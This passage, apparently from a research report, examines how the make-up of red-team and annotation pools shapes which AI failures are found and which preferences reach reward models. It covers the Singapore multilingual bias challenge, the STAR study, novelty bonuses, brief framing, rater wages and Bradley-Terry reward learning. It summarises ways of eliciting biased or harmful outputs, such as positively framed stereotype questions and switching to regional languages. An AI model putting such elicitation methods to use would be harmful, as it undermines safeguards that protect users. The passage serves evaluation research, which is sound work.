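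These differences can't be attributed to the testers alone, because the red-teamers were told to break the applications and the ordinary users were told to plan a meal or a trip. The scores also combine trained annotators' judgments with the testers' own impressions. For the television guide, the annotators' part of the score was almost the same for red-teamers (3.75) and ordinary users (3.58), and the gap came from the users' own reports. The whole pilot had 508 annotated dialogues, so the scores are better treated as an illustration than as a measurement of which testers find which failures.

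Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited for cultural knowledge instead. In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. A partner institute in each country helped IMDA find them. The experts tested four models for stereotypes about people in their own countries, using both English and a regional language.

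The testers influenced the results before they wrote any prompts. In online workshops, they chose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. Those from India also gave priority to caste, and those from South Korea to physical appearance. A team from elsewhere might not have thought to look for these.

In half a day the experts produced 1,335 successful prompts, of which 69.4 percent were in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the figure. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), which sent some of the testers, the experts had to use English for the first two hours and could use English or a regional language for the next two. Regional languages therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the successes, although the experts could use them only in the second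 half of the session.

This makes the result more striking, but it doesn't show that the models failed more often per attempt in regional languages. The experts may have written faster in their own languages, and they had two hours of practice before they could use them. If regional languages also made up 69.4 percent of all attempts, the success rate would have been the same as in English.

The scoring rules affected the findings too. IMDA rewarded single-turn prompts because it wanted to reuse them in automated tests, so testers had a reason to avoid longer conversations. Of the successful prompts, 86.1 percent worked within a single turn, but this incentive makes the figure weaker evidence that bias is easy to elicit.

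Questions that framed a stereotype positively were especially successful. For example, experts asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people, rather than the ugliest. Someone who doesn't know South Korea could ask the same question but might not realise that the answer repeats a local stereotype.

In December IMDA gave the same kind of task to more than 300 online participants from seven of the nine countries. Its summary doesn't compare their finds with those of the experts, which could have shown whether choosing experts made a difference. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part in a later challenge on leaks of private data. IMDA's Darshini Ramiah says in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that appear robust in English can fail when users switch to another language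 or regional slang. Both exercises support testing in more languages, but neither measures how much speakers of those languages add per attempt.

### Are people better at finding failures that affect their own group?

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested more directly the assumption that groups differ. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a company chatbot. Testers received computer-generated instructions that named a rule for the chatbot to break. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out about half of these attacks, and other people carried out the rest.

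The two sets of testers did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded, so q in the discovery model may have been about the same for both. This counts against the idea that people are always better at finding failures that affect their own group.

Several things could explain the result. Many stereotypes about race and gender are so well known that outsiders can easily use them in an attack. The instructions also told everyone which group and which type of harm to target, so testers didn't need personal experience that might have suggested these to them. All the attacks were in English, so no one could benefit from knowing another language, as a Zulu speaker would when looking for faults in Zulu. A real difference may also exist even though the measured one wasn't statistically significant. The result is good evidence about directed attacks that use familiar prejudices, but it provides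 little evidence about faults that take a particular language or professional knowledge to find.

Background mattered more when people judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule on hate speech in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, not a significant difference. The gap for hate speech is a safer finding than the gap for the two rules combined, because the paper gives 45 percent for group members but two different figures for outsiders, 30 percent in the text and 39 percent in the table of results.

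Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, similar to those that worked well in Singapore. Outsiders were more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user wrote. So a tester may produce a failure and not recognise it. Someone who gets a harmful answer in 4 percent of attempts but recognises it only half the time has an effective q of 2 percent. A red team drawn from one group could fail to recognise some of the failures it produces, even if its attacks are as good as anyone's.

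Recruiting a balanced team was difficult even for a well-funded company that paid living-wage rates. Weidinger and colleagues fell short of their targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

They also compared the topics of their testers' conversations with the topics in two earlier exercises and in conversations that real users had flagged because a model did something undesirable. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, which cover roughly 3,000 to 4,000 conversations from each source.

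| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Help with malicious acts | Under 1% | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Account passwords and security | 3% | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

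Ordinary advice was the most common subject among the flagged conversations, but red-teamers hardly touched it. This is some of the clearest evidence that red-teaming can focus on different problems from the ones users meet. It doesn't prove that the red teams missed serious failures. A user might flag a dull restaurant recommendation, and a red team has good reason to care more about whether a model helps with crimes. The comparison also involves different models, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files, as real users sometimes can.

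It also does not show that the make-up of the teams caused the gap. STAR's conversations were mostly about gender, race and medicine because its instructions asked for those subjects. The hackers at DEF CON may have spent so much time on passwords because of their interests, their instructions or both.

People who do this work professionally have noticed a similar gap. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. The paper reports that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release. Only two of the interviewees were women, and none was older than 35. But the researchers recruited them through social networks and personal referrals, so the sample can't show how many women or older people work in the field.

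### Paying the same people to look somewhere new

If testers keep finding the same faults, a developer could pay them more for unusual ones. In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tried this in two experiments, with 521 and 554 people recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. They asked each person to get harassing replies from a small, weakly guarded model in three separate chats.

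Software scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. It also scored each reply's novelty by how much its meaning differed from the most similar earlier reply in the same experimental group, excluding the current chat. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to earn a bonus based only on the harassment score. The others saw both scores as they worked and earned a bonus based on their product.

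In the first experiment, the novelty score was at most 1, so multiplying by it could only reduce the bonus. A reply that scored 0.6 for harassment and 0.4 for novelty would earn 60 percent of the full bonus in the group paid for harassment alone, but 24 percent in the group also paid for novelty. The lower bonus might have made people in that group try less hard, so in the second experiment the researchers added 1 to the novelty score before multiplying. The same reply would then earn 84 percent (0.6 × 1.4).

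Paying for novelty lowered the combined score in both experiments. The later figures, from Walter's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, are averages of each participant's best reply per chat.

| | Paid for harassment | Paid for harassment × novelty |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 |
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 |
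| **Second experiment** | | |
| Harassment | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined score | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The dissertation calls the fall in the combined score statistically significant in both cases, but the evidence is a little weaker. The researchers had predicted a rise, so the appropriate test allows for a change in either direction. That test gives p-values of 0.050 and 0.074, and the usual threshold is 0.05. The fall in harassment is clearer, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

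The dissertation's claim about exploration is also more modest than the 2025 draft's. According to the draft's summary, paying for novelty pushed people into new areas and raised novelty. In the later figures, average novelty hardly changed, and participants' own messages were only very slightly more varied.

Novelty did rise with the bonus at most thresholds when Walter counted only replies above a minimum harassment score. In the first experiment, for example, replies scoring at least 0.5 for harassment had an average novelty of 0.425 with the bonus and 0.406 without it. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the bonus also affected which replies passed the threshold, so the two sets may have come from different kinds of testers. The result fits the idea that some testers explored more widely while others found it too hard to pursue two goals at once.

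Lower effort probably wasn't the main reason for the fall. In the first experiment, people paid for novelty sent 8.5 messages per chat and the others sent 9.3. In the second, both groups sent nearly the same number, but the combined score still fell. Walter's explanation is that attending to novelty distracted people from getting harmful replies. People could see from the score when a reply was too familiar, but not where to look next.

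Rehse and colleagues assigned the bonuses only after people had signed up, so their experiments measured how bonuses affect effort, not who takes part. A publicly advertised reward for unusual failures might attract people with unusual knowledge, but the experiments didn't test this. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a novelty bonus to make up for a narrow pool, because a bonus doesn't give testers knowledge they lack, such as how to speak Zulu.

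The experiments were open only to people who lived in the United States and had told Prolific they were willing to see harmful, graphic or upsetting content. Both groups therefore lacked people who avoid such material, some of whom may have been victims of harassment.

Walter concludes that choosing skilled testers matters more than designing their incentives, because participants with above-median bonuses produced nearly all of the combined score. This is plausible, but the bonuses depended on the same harassment scores, so the better-paid half was bound to look more productive. The experiments also never compared ways of recruiting testers. Skill in provoking insults from a weak model may differ from the knowledge needed to notice dangerous medical advice.

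### How the brief narrows the search

Testers usually receive instructions on what to look for, which can lead different people to look in the same places. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the instructions for 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 automated. At one extreme, Anthropic simply asked its crowdworkers to make the AI behave badly, while at the other, instructions named a risk and listed its subcategories.

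The researchers then ran simulations to see how much a brief's wording matters. They took five real briefs written for people and had a language model rewrite them for three areas of risk: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. Each version named the risk broadly, more narrowly or with a specific example. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the general area, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest added the example of instructions for making the poison ricin.

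This produced 45 briefs. For each one, an AI attacker generated 100 attacks and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Excluding technical failures left 20,812 results.

The attacks succeeded 18.3 percent of the time with the broadest briefs, 16.1 percent with the middle ones and 17.3 percent with the narrowest. These differences are small, but some models showed much larger ones. On the largest model, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time with the broadest briefs and about 5 percent with the others, probably because naming a notorious danger set off the model's safeguards. The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target.

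Briefs with examples had a success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Briefs that defined the harm did worse, at 15.1 percent, than those that didn't, at 18.7 percent. The researchers didn't randomly assign these features, which came with the five original briefs. Those briefs also differed in other ways, so adding an example to a particular brief might not have the same effect. Medium-length briefs did worst, but length wasn't randomly assigned either, since the researchers only measured it after the rewriting.

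Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is largely a design decision. Their simulations partly support this, since the area of risk named in the brief affected an attack's odds of success nearly as much as the choice of model did. But they measured how often attacks succeeded, not coverage. A brief that produces a hundred versions of one failure could have a higher success rate than one that uncovers ten different failures. The simulations also had no human testers, who might interpret the same brief more freely or ignore parts of it.

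The STAR study is a more concrete example of a brief affecting coverage. The chatbot's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes didn't differ significantly between races or between genders, but it did differ for some combinations of the two, including certain groups of non-white women. Weidinger and colleagues found this because their instructions combined race and gender. A brief that treated them separately could have missed it, whoever the testers were.

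It can be hard to tell whether a gap in the results comes from the people who took part or from the brief they were given. If a red team of security specialists reports no dangerous medical advice, they may have lacked the knowledge to find any, or nobody may have asked them to look. To separate these explanations, an organiser would have to give the same brief to different groups and different briefs to similar groups. STAR made the first comparison for attacks on particular races and genders, and found no significant difference between the groups.

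### Whether automated testing removes the skew

Automated red-teaming seems to avoid the participation problem, because an AI attacker doesn't need a prize, free time or a visa. It can also make up for a low chance of success by making many attempts. If each attempt had the specialists' 0.01 percent chance of finding the Zulu fault, 22,500 independent attempts would find it almost 90 percent of the time.

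Those attempts would have to target the right kind of fault, which depends on whoever writes the instructions. If nobody thinks to ask for medical questions in Zulu, the attacking model may have almost no chance of finding a fault there, however many attempts it makes. One model's attempts may also be much alike, as one person's would be, so twenty thousand similar prompts could cover a narrower range of faults than a few hundred from different people.

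A person or an automated judge also has to recognise the failures. In the instruction study, one AI model judged all the replies because there were too many to check by hand. Feffer and colleagues list this as a limitation. If an automated judge can't tell that a drug combination is dangerous, or misses an insult that only members of the targeted group would notice, the report will show no failure even when the attack worked. STAR's annotators judged hate speech differently depending on their backgrounds, so the results can also depend on whose judgments the automated judge is meant to imitate.

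Automation therefore moves some of the skew from the testers to the people who design the tests. There may be far fewer designers, which could make their blind spots matter more, but their choices are easier to inspect and change than the experience of hundreds of testers. Running 45 different briefs takes computing time rather than the months it could take to recruit 45 different groups of people. Automation also reduces how much distressing material testers must write and read, though Feffer and colleagues still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their results.

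IMDA plans to combine the two approaches by turning its experts' prompts into automated tests. Developers could then keep using the experts' knowledge long after the half-day event, but the tests would also preserve the choices that shaped the prompts, including the three kinds of bias that each country prioritized and the preference for single-turn prompts. Similarly, a developer that received one report from Lindiwe, the hospital pharmacist, could generate thousands of variations on her question in Zulu and other languages. Without her report, the developer might never have known to try that question.

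## Paid annotation: how wages and working terms select the people who rate answers

Annotators usually earn money for their time or for each finished task, so they avoid the risk of unpaid work that puts many people off bug bounties. Most never deal with the developer, which uses a contractor or an online platform to find people, test them and decide whom to keep. Because annotation is used to estimate what people prefer, losing particular kinds of people during this process can change the result.

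### From the developer's order to the rater

Outsiders often can't tell which companies supply the raters. Big technology companies usually don't disclose which data-work platforms they rely on, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*. The Dutch nonprofit SOMO found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 such platforms between them.

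The requirements in a job order can exclude most of the world before anyone sees the job. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used the recruitment site Prolific to find people to label quotations about Covid vaccines. They had to be in the United States or Britain, speak English as a first language, have attended some college and have approval ratings of at least 95 percent from earlier work. The job paid $12 an hour, about 1.6 times the US minimum wage. Lindiwe, the hospital pharmacist in Durban, would not qualify because of where she lives. These filters are reasonable for labeling quotations from New Yorkers, but much less so for rating a chatbot with users all over the world.

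Annotation companies also set their own hiring conditions. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with managers and engineers in several countries. Every annotator had a degree in engineering or technology, which their employers required. Managers said degree requirements were also common in Kenya, Nepal and the Philippines, and one said they were a quick way to check English and computer skills. These requirements exclude people who have the skills but not the degree. Many companies also give a coding test, although none of the annotators had ever needed to write code at work.

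Nearly half of the annotators heard about their job from a friend, classmate or other contact, so new recruits probably resemble the people already there. One annotator said that companies preferred new graduates to experienced applicants for long projects because the graduates cost less.

Once people start work, targets can affect who stays. One annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 65, and corrections to rejected work didn't count towards it. Annotators often worked ten hours or more without overtime pay. Managers said people typically left after 12 to 18 months. Most of these annotators labelled images for self-driving cars, not chatbot answers. However, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises similar complaints from other data workers, including alleged pay cuts for missed targets and penalties for sick leave. Such terms probably drive out people who are ill or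 care for children, though neither source measured this.

Finally, quality checks remove people after they have done the work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked crowdworkers whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 because of inattention or poor quality. Everyone still had to be paid, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. This gives developers a strong reason to screen people early.

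Like the reliability scores described earlier, checks based on agreement can also penalise careful people for unusual tastes. The test questions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* came from examples on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. This is a fairer way to detect inattention because it leaves out questions on which careful people disagree.

### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

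The best-documented group of raters is an early one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that was better at following instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI, a data company, and Upwork, a freelancing site. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.

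Candidates first had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as OpenAI's own researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and those answers needed to score about 6 out of 7. OpenAI couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This self-assessment could have favoured confident candidates.

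An agreement test can change the pool of raters. Suppose half of the candidates agree with the researchers 80 percent of the time and the other half agree 65 percent of the time. If the test has 20 questions and the pass mark is 15, about 80 percent of the first group will pass but only 25 percent of the second. The first group will then make up 77 percent of the raters, even if the second group was just as careful and had different tastes.

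OpenAI's figures don't show that this happened on a large scale. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Another group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time and also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. So the screening didn't produce an unusually uniform group. But the comparison can't show whether people who would never sign up with Upwork or Scale AI have similar preferences.

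OpenAI surveyed its raters anonymously, and 19 replied. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, and about 90 percent had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent and Americans 17 percent. More than half called themselves Southeast Asian, although Filipino was the only Southeast Asian nationality reported. The published categories did not include South Asian, so some Bangladeshis probably chose Southeast Asian.

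About half of the raters didn't answer this small survey. Almost 90 percent of those who did said the pay was fair, but raters who found it unfair may have ignored the survey or already left.

OpenAI's customers also influenced the ratings, because they wrote about 80 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model. They wrote them on a website where they could try out OpenAI's models. OpenAI accepted no more than 200 prompts from each user, which kept a few enthusiasts from dominating. More than 96 percent of the whole dataset was in English, so the Filipino and Bangladeshi raters were mostly judging answers for English-speaking customers.

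### What developers disclose now

Developers have since published much less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the useful information came from 2022 and 2023. For one early project, Anthropic reported using US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It selected the most prolific workers and didn't screen for agreement. About 68 percent were white. Selecting people by output avoids favouring the researchers' tastes, but it presumably favours fast workers with plenty of free time.

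For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that several data-work platforms recruit and manage its workers. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not how many raters made them or what their backgrounds were. Chalkidis found no information on how Alibaba recruited raters for its Qwen models. Besides secrecy, one possible reason developers now disclose less about raters is that they use AI models to produce much of their training data.

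*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. One of its 100 questions covers how a company's data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but 55 of the questions were new and some of the others were stricter than before, so companies' behaviour can't explain all of the fall.

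Laws in California and the European Union now require AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these laws won't make companies accountable while the practices and standards behind the data remain hidden. For example, a summary could include the fact that a company bought a million ratings but omit that most of the raters were graduates under 35.

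### What the same wage means in different places

Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* that workers at Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for a safety filter. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

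Tan and Cabato (2023) reported in The Washington Post that many freelancers in the Philippines on Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, earned far less than the minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region. Thirty-four of the 36 workers they interviewed said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Karya, an Indian nonprofit that collects language data, paid at least $5 an hour in 2023, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, according to another report by Perrigo. Low pay for this work is therefore partly a choice by the companies that buy it.

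A wage attracts people who can't easily earn more elsewhere. The table shows who would accept each of three hourly rates if pay were the only consideration. The people and their other earnings are made up.

| Person | Could otherwise earn | $3 an hour | $15 an hour | $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed graduate in Nairobi | $1.50 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Shop worker in Ohio | $13 | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
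| Lindiwe in Durban | $18 | Declines | Declines | Accepts |
| Lawyer in New York | $150 | Declines | Declines | Declines |

A developer paying $15 an hour in both countries would get graduates in Kenya and shop workers in the United States. If it compared their ratings, it could mistake a difference in education for a difference between countries. Weighting each country correctly wouldn't solve this, because the same wage attracts people from different parts of each country's labour market.

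Higher pay would widen this pool if anyone could take the job, but a company that pays $120 an hour will usually ask for professional credentials. The pay would attract Lindiwe, but the credential requirement would exclude the graduate and the shop worker.

The advertised rate can also overstate what people earn. AFP describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. If each task took two minutes, she would earn $1.50 to $7.50 an hour, or half that if she spent as long looking for tasks as doing them. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and time spent waiting for work among data workers' complaints. Waiting for the next task is easier for people who have savings to cover their rent.

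Many people accept such terms because they have few alternatives. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa often have very short contracts and no written terms. It links the growth of outsourcing there to high youth unemployment. Fairwork (2025), a project that studies working conditions, reports that Kenya's government has promoted AI work as a way to employ young people. Raters hired this way are likely to be younger and less securely employed than the general public.

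### Doctors, lawyers and recent graduates

Developers now also buy ratings from professionals through expert marketplaces. Mercor, one of the largest, said in October 2025 that its experts earned an average of more than $85 an hour. A year later, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

Typical rates are lower and vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives the median advertised rate for each platform. The figures below are from December 4, 2026.

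| Type of work | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Jobs in English | $12 | $160 |

Part of each gap is due to the platforms hiring in different countries, but large gaps remain among jobs open to US residents. Among these jobs, the median for law, medicine and finance combined was $300 on one platform and $24 on another. The median for mathematics and science, where doctoral graduates are especially useful, was $90 across all platforms. These are advertised rates, which don't show how many hours of work people get. Still, the highest median for medicine is about 90 times the best hourly pay that TIME reported at Sama.

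Good pay attracts some doctors and lawyers more than others. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who answered an ad for AI training work because he needed money before starting a doctorate in literature. People like these may be very knowledgeable, but they aren't a random sample of their professions. A busy hospital doctor is probably less likely to join than one who has just left a job.

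The terms favour people who can start immediately. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a writer with the pseudonym Katya. She saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but closed the page on learning that she had to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. A few weeks later, still unemployed and short of money, she received an invitation from Mercor and did the interview.

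Mercor's offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She accepted and enjoyed the work, but lost it when the project stopped after two days. The next offer came on a Sunday evening and required her to attend a training call 45 minutes after signing the contract. Someone with a secure job could have refused at any of these points.

On her first project, Katya and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging an answer. Developers want such criteria because they can test computer code automatically, but not professional writing or financial analysis. Experts who write criteria may each have more influence than an ordinary rater, because a developer can apply one person's criteria to many answers.

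On her second project, Katya judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the conversations seemed to be with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A professional writer may be good at spotting clumsy English, but the learners know better whether a reply was too difficult or discouraging.

Switching to experts therefore helps more with some questions than with others. Lindiwe would judge better than most people whether two medicines are safe together, so a developer has little reason to ask a representative sample of the public. But patients know better than she does whether they understood the answer. In the earlier example of novices and experts, hiring even better experts would not have made the chatbot's answers less terse.

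### What experiments on pay have measured

Experiments on online work mostly show how pay affects how much work people do, not who accepts the job. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) hired people on Mechanical Turk to put traffic photographs in chronological order and, in a second experiment, to solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them more accurately. People who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others.

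In the puzzle experiment, people did better work for less money when they were paid for each completed puzzle than when they were paid for each word. Mason and Watts assigned the pay rates to people who had already accepted the job, so their results can show how pay affected effort but not whether a higher advertised wage would have attracted more careful people.

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) also varied the purpose of the work. They asked people to count malaria parasites in images of blood and told them the work was for either a charity or a profit-making company. Higher pay got the work done faster, and working for the charity made people more accurate. Higher pay didn't cancel out the gain in accuracy, although some psychologists had expected money to weaken people's wish to help.

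Chandler and Kapelner (2013), in *Breaking monotony with meaning*, came closer to measuring who accepts the work. They hired about 2,500 people in the United States and India to label medical images, and told only some of them that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers. People who knew this were more likely to take part and did more work, but the quality of their work didn't change significantly. The malaria experiment had a different result, so it is unclear whether a good cause makes people more accurate.

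None of these experiments tested whether the people who joined for better pay or a good cause would have preferred different chatbot answers. The tasks had right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. To test how pay affects preference ratings, a developer would have to advertise the same annotation job at different wages, record who accepted each offer and compare their ratings of the same answers.

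### Piece rates, speed and AI

Paying per task rewards people who work quickly. Suppose a platform pays 20 cents to compare two long answers. Someone who reads both carefully might take three minutes and earn $4 an hour, while someone who skims them for 30 seconds would earn $24. A third person could paste both answers into a chatbot, copy its choice in ten seconds and earn $72. If careful raters can earn $6 an hour elsewhere, some will leave (a selection effect) and others will start to skim (an effort effect).

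Hourly pay removes this direct reward for speed, but an employer can bring it back by setting a target. The Indian annotators had fixed salaries and still preferred easy tasks, because a difficult image counted no more towards their target than a simple one.

Many online workers use AI to complete tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the summaries involved AI. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34 percent of the Prolific users surveyed had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers online surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks.

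These studies covered writing and surveys, so they don't show how many people use AI to compare chatbot answers. AI use could be more common for this task, because choosing an answer takes one click and leaves no text for a detector to examine, or less common, because reading two short answers takes little effort. Some employers also install monitoring software, as Mercor did on Katya's computer, but this may put off people who value their privacy.

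Agreement checks may do little to stop AI use. If a chatbot usually makes the same choice as most raters, someone who copies it will look reliable. AI use can also make a pool appear more varied than it is. If 50 raters from 20 countries all consult the same chatbot, the ratings will mostly reflect its choices, even though the developer's records list 20 nationalities.

### People who rate answers for free

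Some raters are paid nothing but get free use of leading models. On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, or fewer than three votes each. These visitors bring a wider range of backgrounds and questions than a small group of employees could.

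But visitors have to know about the site and enjoy comparing models, or at least want free access to them. Chiang and colleagues expected most to be AI hobbyists and researchers. Paying voters might attract other people, but it would also give everyone a reason to vote quickly.

Developers have also used votes from people who weren't thinking about chatbots. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic first trained its early reward models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using signals such as users' upvotes. On a programming site, these votes come from people who care enough about the subject to read other people's answers.

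Anyone who uses a chatbot can click its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so these ratings can come from a wider group than paid annotators. OpenAI used these clicks in training an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The people who click are users with real questions, so they are closer to the target population than contractors are. But most users have little reason to click unless an answer particularly pleases or annoys them.

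Suppose one answer in ten is bad, and users rate 5 percent of the bad answers and 1 percent of the good ones, always honestly. Of 10,000 answers, the 1,000 bad ones receive 50 thumbs-down clicks and the 9,000 good ones receive 90 thumbs-up clicks. About 36 percent of the ratings are then negative, although only 10 percent of the answers are bad.

Clicking a button doesn't require a degree, an interview or a contract. Lindiwe, a pharmacist, could give a thumbs-down to dangerous advice in Zulu during her lunch break. But someone who disliked a correct warning could click the same button, and without a comment the developer couldn't easily tell which rating came from a pharmacist.

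## How the raters' preferences reach the model

Developers train chatbots using a reward model that predicts which answers raters would choose, so a skewed pool of raters can affect answers that no rater saw.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula from earlier turns the gap between two answers' hidden scores into the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

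Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the usual way to find the scores, which is to pick the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose A over B. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the scores gave to that choice. If A and B have equal scores, the average penalty is 0.693. If A leads by 1 point, it rises to 0.713, because the scores now exaggerate A's popularity. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.673, when A leads by 0.41, which is ln(0.60/0.40). The predicted share of choices for A then equals the actual share.

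In a made-up example, someone asks a chatbot which painkiller to take. Answer A names one immediately, and answer B first asks what other medicines the person takes. Younger people, who mostly take no other medicines, choose A 70 percent of the time, while older people choose it 20 percent. The chatbot has equal numbers of younger and older users, but 80 percent of its raters are younger.

| | Younger | Older | Choices for A | Reward gap (A minus B) |
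|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80% | 20% | 60% | +0.41 |
| Users | 50% | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |

The raters' choices give A the higher score, although most users would prefer B. The result flips only because the skew is large. A and B would tie if younger people made up 60 percent of the pool, and B would win by too small a margin if they made up less.

A reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated. If it learns from many questions like this one that people dislike being asked about their medicines, it could also give a lower score to an answer about herbal remedies that asks about them.

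Training can then turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. The usual method rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. Ideal training multiplies the odds of answer A by exp(gap/β). Suppose the chatbot originally gives A and B equally often. With β at 1, it would give A 60 percent of the time after training, matching the raters' preference. With β at 0.1, it would give A 98 percent of the time, whereas scores from a representative pool would have brought A down to 12 percent.

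### Disagreements the reward model can't see

A standard reward model receives the question and the answers but no information about who rated them. If 60 percent of ratings favor answer A over answer B, the model gets the same data whether every rater wavers between the two or two groups firmly disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information "hidden context". They prove that if the disagreement amounts to random noise that is similar for every answer, the scores rank the answers by their average value to people, so the missing information does little harm.

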